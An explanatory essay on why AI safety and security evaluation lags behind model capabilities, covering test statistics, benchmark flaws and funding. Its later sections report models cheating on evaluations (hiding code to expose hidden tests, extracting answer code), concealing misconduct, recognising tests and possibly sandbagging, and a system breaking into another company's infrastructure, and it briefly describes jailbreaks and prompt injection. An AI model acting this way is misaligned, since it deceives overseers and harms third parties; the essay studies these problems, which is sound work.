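# Underinvestment in AI safety and security evaluation, and its effect on deployment

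## What safety and security evaluation is, and the argument for funding it

Safety and security evaluation is the structured testing of artificial intelligence (AI) models for the harm they can do and the ways attackers can manipulate or steal them. The companies that build the models run these tests, as do several government institutes and a few independent organisations. Since 2023, researchers and officials have argued that this testing lags behind what the models can do, that it is underfunded, and that organisations which might use the models therefore cannot tell how far to trust them.

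Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a system that uses one of the most capable AI models on the market to read patient records, draft discharge letters and book follow-up appointments. The system needs access to the records database, and the hospital's head of IT asks for evidence that connecting the two is safe. The vendor can pass on the system card, a document in which the model's developer describes the model's properties and risks. The card will probably contain test scores and may mention outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, found that system cards often omit the testers' methods and sometimes their names. Even a complete card would not have been written with this hospital's database in mind.

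### Basic terms

The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, which in this case is the letter. The system is the model plus whatever the vendor has built around it: the software that fetches the records, the filters on the output, and the permissions that determine whether the model may move an appointment or only suggest a new date. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time. Brundage and colleagues include models up to one year behind the best.

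A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's network software has that capability even if it normally refuses to look for one.

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model or system can or does cause harm, through misuse or through its own unintended behaviour. For example, testers might run a thousand old cases through a hospital's AI system and count the letters it writes that give a wrong dose. A security evaluation tests whether attackers can manipulate, misuse or steal the model, the system or the data it handles. Testers might hide an instruction in a referral letter and check whether the system follows it and sends out another patient's file. The boundary between the two is not fixed. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, count a criminal's use of a model under safety and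 use "security" only for protecting the model, its data and the computers around it.

Testers commonly use two methods, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as medical exam questions, scored the same way for every model so that anyone can compare them. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and improvise, as when a team spends two weeks trying to prompt the hospital's system into releasing records. How much red-teaming finds depends on the skill of the team, so a failed attack may reflect the team's limits more than the system's security.

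An audit is broader than a test. An independent auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit gives.

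Assurance is the process of measuring, checking and communicating how far people can rely on a system. For the hospital, it would start with the developer's benchmarks, continue with an outside audit and a trial on the hospital's own wards, and end with a report that the head of IT can understand. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* gives the purpose as "justified trust", meaning trust that has good grounds and can be demonstrated to others. It also holds that assurance matters most at the level of the system, which is the level at which the hospital has to decide.

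### Who needs to know what

Before releasing a model, the developer, the company that trains it, needs to know whether the model can do anything dangerous enough to call for delay or stronger safeguards, and whether the safeguards work. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else, but it also wants to launch on time. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

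A third-party evaluator is a body that neither develops nor uses the model. It checks whether the developer's claims are true, and it must also consider whether it has seen enough to judge. Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can, but cannot see its inner workings or the company's internal documents.

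The operator is the organisation that uses the model in its own service, here the hospital. Jake Taylor helped to set up the US government's AI testing body in 2023 and now heads the company Axiomatic AI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that published evaluations should show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. An operator such as the hospital needs to know which letters the model gets right every time, which kinds of patient cause it to make mistakes, and what nobody has tested yet.

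An evaluation that answers one party's questions does not answer another's. A developer may carefully establish that its model gives no real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, but the hospital will still not know how well the model handles discharge letters. One evaluation can also depend on another. Brundage and colleagues argue that an inspection of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model. Results also go out of date, because developers often update their systems without giving outside evaluators a chance to retest them.

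### How governments came to test models

The United Kingdom and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Eleven jurisdictions, including the European Union, India and Singapore, have since followed the model, according to Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), an essay on the OECD's AI blog that does not speak for the OECD. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and worked with a consortium of more than 200 organisations. Taylor remembers the consortium as the part that worked. Outsiders cannot easily check his verdict because NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments when FedScoop reported on it in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

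Calls for public funding began soon after the institutes were founded. Before the U.S. AI Safety Institute was renamed, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency of the Commerce Department, urged Congress to support and fund it. The NTIA reasoned that independent evaluation needs data sets, computing power and access to the systems, and that the government already had some of these and would have to pay for the rest.

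In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The official American reason for testing also changed. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, includes a section titled "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy, the section recommends guidelines for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations, support for the science of measurement, meetings at least twice a year between agencies and researchers, and investment in secure test sites for fields including healthcare. Its key words are performance and reliability, and it contains neither the word "safety" nor a sum of money.

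Elsewhere the plan identifies slow adoption by large organisations as the main obstacle to AI's benefits, with healthcare as its example and distrust as one of the causes. Evaluation, which the previous administration had taken up to contain risk, therefore gained an economic purpose as well, and the case for funding it usually takes this form today.

Testing continued under the new name. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released to the public. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. In autumn 2026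 the American body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The argument and the doubts about it

Different authors carry different parts of the case for funding. In order, it has four premises:

1. Evaluation lags behind capability.
2. It lags partly because too little money goes into it.
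3. The resulting uncertainty distorts decisions about deployment.
4. Public investment would reduce that uncertainty.

Some of the people who argue for funding evaluation would benefit from that funding. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research. This is a reason to want evidence from other sources on how much testing is enough, although they may still be right, and people who test models know best what they cannot test.

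Tiedrich sees a consensus forming about the lag across jurisdictions that otherwise regulate AI very differently. The essay cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report on two ways tests mislead: models produce inflated scores, or the test environment differs from the one in which people will use the model. Taylor adds that AI evaluation is mostly done at the end of development, on a product that ships every six months. He compares this to a chip maker that inspects its wafers only at the end of the line and so learns which ones are bad but not why. Measuring after every step would show where the fault arose while it could still be corrected. One of his examples is from summer 2026, when a system that used OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of the system's hacking ability. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days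 before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

The main doubt is whether evaluation lags to the same degree in every field. In mathematics, checking keeps pace because, as Taylor himself notes, anyone can download a machine-checkable proof and verify it in minutes. An older suspicion is that models seem more capable than they are partly because the tests are bad. *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 OECD.AI article, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissing many capability claims as "benchmark hacking". That view is harder to hold now that models have broken into real companies.

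The claim that evaluation is underfunded rests largely on testimony and budget figures. Taylor recalls that the small team of 2023 had neither the funding nor the access to work alongside the leading developers, and says that the gap has not closed. ABC News puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year. But a small budget does not by itself prove underinvestment, which in economics means that an additional dollar of spending would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. Money may also not be the main constraint. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access, and Brundage and colleagues concede that audits at their two highest levels are not yet feasible, though they hope that research funding would change this.

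Uncertainty can lead the hospital to turn down a system that would have helped its patients, or to connect one that it should have refused. In both cases there is a trust gap, a difference between the operator's confidence and the confidence the evidence justifies. Brundage and colleagues stress the lost benefits. An operator that goes ahead today risks being judged negligent later, because nobody has settled what reasonable care requires. Some insurers also exclude harm from AI altogether.

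The advocates disagree, however, about what is going wrong with adoption. The Action Plan says large organisations are adopting AI too slowly, while Partnership on AI warns that adoption is outpacing trust. Both can be true of different organisations, but they call for different evidence. Partnership on AI cites a 2025 survey in which 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, but this measures public opinion rather than operators' decisions. The most important doubt is about why organisations hesitate. The Action Plan lists poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards alongside distrust, and a hospital may hesitate for any of these reasons.

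Several proposals call for public money. Partnership on AI asks policymakers to invest both in the individual parts of assurance and in the links between them. *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the administration fund benchmarks and evaluation across the many uses of AI. Taylor proposes that Congress pay for government engineers to work inside developers' teams, and that CAISI publish part of its evaluations. Brundage and colleagues are more sceptical of government testing, because most governments struggle to hire and keep experts and to match the industry's speed. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with public money going into research on how to audit.

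Critics of the present arrangement worry that even good tests can change nothing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings, and reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. This means that a hospital, for example, cannot act on the unpublished results.

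## What a test result can and cannot show about an AI model

A test records how a model behaved on inputs the testers chose, but a hospital using the model wants to know how it will behave with future patients. Statistical methods can use test results to predict that behavior, but only under conditions that tests of AI models often fail to meet. A larger budget would help with some of those conditions and make little difference to others.

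### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose the hospital runs the system on 300 old cases and a doctor finds no wrong dose in any of the letters. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance that 300 independent letters all have the right dose is (1 − p)^300. If p were 2%, that would happen in about one in 430 tests, so the hospital can fairly conclude that p is lower than 2%. If p were 0.1%, it would happen in about 74% of tests, so a test with no errors gives the hospital very little reason to think that p is below 0.1%.

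Statisticians usually use a 5% threshold. They find the failure rate p at which n trials in a row would have a 5% chance of producing no failures, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most 1% of the time. If it then sends a million letters, up to 10,000 could contain a wrong dose.

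The 10,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero, but this test cannot distinguish zero from several hundred. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 trials with no wrong dose. Checking those letters at two minutes each would take a doctor 10,000 hours, or at least five years of full-time work. A single wrong dose would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials. The hospital could have a second AI model check the letters, but it would then need another test to find out how often that model misses a wrong dose.

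More funding helps with this part of the problem, but inefficiently, because each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many trials. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

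There can also be fewer independent trials than cases. If the 300 cases are really 30 patients, each described in ten slightly different wordings, and the wording hardly affects the model's answers, then the hospital has run closer to 30 independent trials and the limit is about 10%. Strictly speaking, an update to the model resets the count to zero, unless someone can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

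The trials must also resemble the real caseload. Suppose that 2% of the hospital's patients are on dialysis, which changes the safe dose of many drugs. A random sample of 300 cases will contain about six of them. Even if all six letters are clean, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among dialysis patients (calculated with the exact equation, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials). The 300 trials can therefore support a reassuring statement about patients in general but almost none about the patients most at risk. If the testers picked convenient cases and left out dialysis patients, the trials provide no evidence about that group.

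Omissions of this kind may be common. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that evaluators test general-purpose systems with a cognitively typical adult in mind, although such adults are a minority of users. In one of its examples, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. The paper collects incidents but does not count which users each test leaves out, so its evidence better supports the claim that the omission does harm than any claim about how often it occurs.

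### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/n rule describes how often a system fails on ordinary requests. It does not hold when someone chooses requests to make the system fail, which is the case security evaluation addresses.

If one wording in a million, hidden in a referral letter, made a hospital's AI system send out another patient's file, a test with 300,000 randomly chosen wordings would miss it about three times in four. An attacker would start from tricks that worked on other systems and adjust them based on how this one responds, rather than choosing wordings at random. Once he found the wording, he could use it in every letter he sent, and the failure rate on those letters would be 100%.

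Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying many times. A test of 300 trials with no failures cannot rule out a 1% failure rate, and at that rate an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The hospital may tolerate a 1% failure rate for clerical errors that a nurse will catch, but an attacker may need only one success to leak the patient database.

Real attacks have often used changes so simple that nobody had thought to test them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and other research in which they did so by writing in a language that was rare in the model's training data. Testers can add both methods to future tests, but they cannot include methods that nobody has discovered.

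A red team can therefore report only that people with particular skills and tools tried for a particular length of time and succeeded or failed. The result also depends on the team's instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model, and some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives reproducible results at all. A richer evaluator can hire better attackers for longer, which makes a failed attack more informative, but no number of failed attacks can be converted into a percentage the way clean trials can.

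### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

The discussion so far has assumed that tests measure the right thing. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim and predicts how the model will behave in use. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" are harder to define than a wrong dose, and benchmarks with those names may measure something else.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of the problem. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language model benchmarks drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and what its makers concluded. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks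 used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and about 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

The findings on sampling affect the hospital's calculation. The makers of 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get, and the makers of another 27% took some of them that way. Only 17% of the benchmarks included any questions drawn at random from a defined set of tasks. A score on any of the others may be accurate for the questions in the benchmark, but no formula extends it to other questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for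 language models.

The review covers only academic benchmarks from papers published through 2024, not the private tests of developers and government institutes. The benchmarks mostly measure general capabilities, and about 8% concern alignment. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. These limits give little reason to expect that the private tests are better, though nobody can check whether they are.

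The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and behaviour in use an "evaluation gap". In one study it cites, models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the unadjusted versions. Another study examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. A hospital that chose its system by benchmark score would have had no warning of either problem.

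### A test of whether written scores predict laboratory skill

The direct way to find out whether a benchmark predicts real-world results is to have people use the model for the real task and measure what happens. Biology is the best example. Frontier models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Developers treat this as a warning that the models might help an amateur make a biological weapon, although the tests involve neither amateurs nor laboratory work.

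Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, supplied both. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to decide which materials to request from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

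The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% of people with access succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with access also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

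The trial does not show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size formula suggests that a 90% chance would have required roughly 440 people in each group. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

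More money could have paid for a trial six times the size, but it could not have made the cells grow faster. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, so participants used its predecessors for most of the summer. Developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that frontier models can do. A developer that must decide about a release within weeks cannot wait for an experiment like this one, and some outside testers told Axios that they now get only days (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

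### How benchmarks wear out

Developers therefore fall back on benchmarks, which take hours to run. A benchmark is useful only as long as models get a fair number of questions wrong. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated, and developers can no longer use it to tell a strong model from a stronger one or to see whether a new model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

New benchmarks can now become too easy for frontier models within months. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects, was made harder and more realistic than its predecessor so that it would last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In computer security, Cisco built an internal benchmark because it could not measure its new models well with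 existing benchmarks. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the test.

Replacing a saturated benchmark gets more expensive as models improve, because the new questions must be hard for them. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation-building company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark in which models would have to find serious, unpublished flaws. Canal says he would have to buy knowledge of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each on the market where hackers sell them, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

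Hard questions are also a problem because few people can check the answers. SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, was meant to solve this for programming. In each task, the model receives a description of a software fault and has to repair it, and hidden tests then check whether the repair works. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and kept 500. Scores climbed, but progress then slowed, with a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown was due to the models or the tasks.

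OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail the task description never mentioned. For example, a model could pass one task only if it happened to name a new function "get_annotation". The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that score, and at least part of the apparent slowdown in their progress came from the benchmark.

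OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. It had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repairs or the exact wording of some tasks, which means that they had seen them in training, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI had already seen evidence of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a setting that the description left out, yet the model's written reasoning included the name of the setting and the software version that introduced it.

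OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The top score was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed many broken ones too. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed what the tests checked for or found the answer somewhere.

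Test questions can contain errors even when they are newly written and kept secret. FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, and that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026 its operator, the research institute Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The benchmark was well funded and had OpenAI's support. More money might have paid for more checking at the start, but the errors came to light in 2026 partly because models had become good enough to find them.

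### Models that cheat

A model can also get the right answer without solving the problem. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

The clearest measurement of how cheating affects a result comes from METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested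 with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the hidden tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to count those attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on the decision.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
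|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have completed the task honestly if it had not found the shortcut, and in that case the standard method understates its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids that choice, but it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

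METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but it means the judgement about risk rested mainly on evidence from outside METR's own test. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

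Tighter test environments would stop some of the cheating, but they take money and engineering time. Each fix removes only the loopholes that someone has noticed, and a more capable model will look for others. In the worst case, it will look outside the test, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

METR found the misbehaviour partly reassuring. The model cheated openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it concealing misconduct on other occasions, so METR thought a more dangerous tendency would probably have come to light too. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer such faults, since it might have learned to hide them. METR adds that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or only hides its faults, because answering that question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

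### Models that recognise a test

A model can hide misconduct during a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange looked like someone trying to get a real task done, and counted how many answers pointed to a test.

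AUROC measures how well a model tells test transcripts from real ones. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model did best, which suggests that the ability will keep improving.

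Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked outright whether each transcript came from a test. But they also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and a model could have concealed its ability by giving wrong answers. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from any one company's private traffic. The models' ranking can also change depending on which company's models wrote the transcripts of real use. Despite these doubts, current models separate tests from real use far better than chance.

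Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. On that question, they cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals that correspond to a model's awareness of being tested, and its safety-related behaviour changed. A model that detects a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in the simulation is real. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

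Running more trials does not help if a model can recognise that it is being tested. The 3/n rule accounts only for chance errors, which shrink as the number of trials grows. If the model recognises the test every time, even 300,000 clean trials would show precisely only how it behaves under test. The hospital has a small advantage over the developer because its old cases are real referrals with real spelling mistakes, which may be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary work than questions a researcher invented. Li and colleagues list building realistic test material among the field's unsolved problems. Evaluators could also look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, but black-box access rules this out.

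They recommend that evaluators measure how easily a model can recognise each test and publish that figure next to the result, so that readers know how much to discount it.

### When an imperfect test still informs

Testing can still be useful despite its limits. Defenders of current practice can argue that every measuring instrument has errors and that a rough measurement is usually better than none. This argument is correct for some uses of a test and wrong for others.

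A failure is more informative than a pass. If the hospital's system puts a wrong dose into one letter out of 300, the hospital knows that the system can make this error, however badly it chose the test cases. Similarly, if a red team gets hold of the patient database, the hospital knows that this can happen. Nobody can put a number on a pass unless all the conditions above are met. Tests of a model's character are an exception, because a model that misbehaves in an obvious simulation might behave properly elsewhere. The rule is reliable for tests of skill, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks unless it cheats or has seen the answers.

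A benchmark with errors can still show which of two models is better, even if its absolute scores are wrong. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, every model's score rose and their order stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing blog. Wrong answer keys affect every model about equally, but contamination and cheating affect models unequally, because one model may have seen more of the test than another or be more likely to exploit a bug. A hospital choosing between two vendors can therefore make some use of a benchmark with random mistakes, but should be wary of one whose questions have been online for years.

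An imprecise experiment can still rule out extreme effects. The biology trial could not settle whether AI models helped beginners a little or not at all, but it made it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 multiplied a beginner's chances of success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. Anyone who had expected a tenfold increase based on the written benchmarks should have changed their mind, at least about those models and beginners.

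Several weak tests can together support a conclusion that none could support alone, as long as they do not share a weakness. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Three benchmarks drawn from the same public software projects would add much less to one another, because a model that had memorised one would probably know the others.

The reader of a test result needs to know how the testers picked the cases, how many there were, who or what marked the answers, how the testers treated cheating, and whether the system they tested is the one for sale. The hospital needs this information to calculate whether the limit is 1% or 39%, and to work out how much the remaining uncertainty matters for its decision.

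Trials that take place after launch are the most representative, because every patient is real and there is no test for the model to recognise. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* therefore recommends evaluation throughout a system's life. The drawback is that failures also affect real patients, and the method works only if somebody is looking for those failures. Such monitoring is still unusual in medicine. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2026 study in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them in use.

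## What underinvestment means and why the market supplies too little evaluation

More spending on evaluation can pay for more trials, better attackers and newer test questions, but at some point another test costs more than it is worth. Evaluation is underfunded only if spending stops before that point.

Suppose that 400 hospitals use the same system for their discharge letters. For $300,000, specialists could mark a set of dialysis cases to show whether the system gets those patients' doses right. The result would save each hospital $5,000 by preventing errors, or $2 million in total, so there is underinvestment if nobody builds the set. A second set would cost another $300,000 and make the answer slightly more precise, which is worth $500 to each hospital, or $200,000 in total. Because the second set would cost more than it is worth, it should not be built, however little the hospitals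 spend on testing.

Economists write the rule as ΣMB = MC, where MB is the benefit one person or organisation gets from the next unit of testing, summed over everyone affected (including people who never buy the product), and MC is the cost of that unit. More testing is worth paying for as long as the summed benefit exceeds the cost. Showing underinvestment requires a rough estimate of what the next test would cost and what benefit it would bring, and the total spent so far is a poor guide to either.

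### The ratio of 72,500 to 1

The usual argument still relies on totals. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). ABC News reports that the US government's AI testing centre is allocated $10 million a year. The first sum is about 72,500 times the second.

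But the ratio doesn't by itself show that evaluation is underfunded, because the two sums buy different things. The $725 billion pays largely for data centres and chips that the companies expect to earn money with for years, while the $10 million pays for a year of a government office's work. If the four companies halved their spending, the ratio would fall to 36,250 to 1 even if nobody ran another test. Similarly, a fire inspector earns a tiny fraction of what the buildings she inspects cost, but that doesn't mean there are too few inspectors.

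The comparison also leaves out most of the organisations involved. The four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Both signed testing agreements with the American centre in 2024, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). The government centre is one of many testers, and some of the new data centres will also be used for testing.

### What is known about spending outside government

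Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time evaluating the safety of frontier models at specialised non-profits and government institutes. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20. Assuming, for illustration, 300 such people each costing $400,000 a year including computing, the total is $120 million. The ratio of the four companies' capital spending to that total drops to about 6,000 to 1, before counting what developers spend on their own tests.

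Developers' own spending is probably the largest item and certainly the least known. Brundage and colleagues say that many frontier developers invest substantially in safety and security, but they give no sum, and there seems to be no public total for the industry. A published total for evaluation would be hard to interpret anyway, because developers also run tests to see whether training is going well, so a large total could include very little spending on safety. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the company's site, gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 research models. Its makers released 154 intermediate versions of each model, a total of 2,464, and other researchers calculated that testing every version could cost more than training the models.

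Philanthropy and payments from developers fund outside evaluators, in proportions that are not public. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, an advocacy article that asks Congress for research money, describes philanthropic funding as limited but gives no total. Investors and insurers have begun to take an interest. For example, the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard under which businesses that build on audited models would get better insurance terms. The amount that investors and insurers pay for testing is also unknown.

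### What a test costs

The price of running an existing test is easier to find, and it can be very low. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps), reports a cost of $1,500 for testing seven agents on about 1,000 tasks each. The prices and quantities in its appendix imply a total of about $2,400, which is still low.

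| Test | Approximate cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-Bench | $1,500 to $2,400 | Seven agents, about 1,000 safety tasks each |
| GAIA, a test of general assistants | $8 to $2,829 | One agent, one run |
| PaperBench, in which an agent replicates research papers | $9,500 | One agent, 20 papers, one run |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $40,000 | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each |
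| The same leaderboard with eight runs | $320,000 | Nine models on nine benchmarks, eight runs each |

The figures below the first row come from Hugging Face, whose article also explains why eight runs can be worth paying for. On one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when testers required success in all eight. A hospital that plans to use a system every day needs the eight-run figure, which costs eight times as much to measure.

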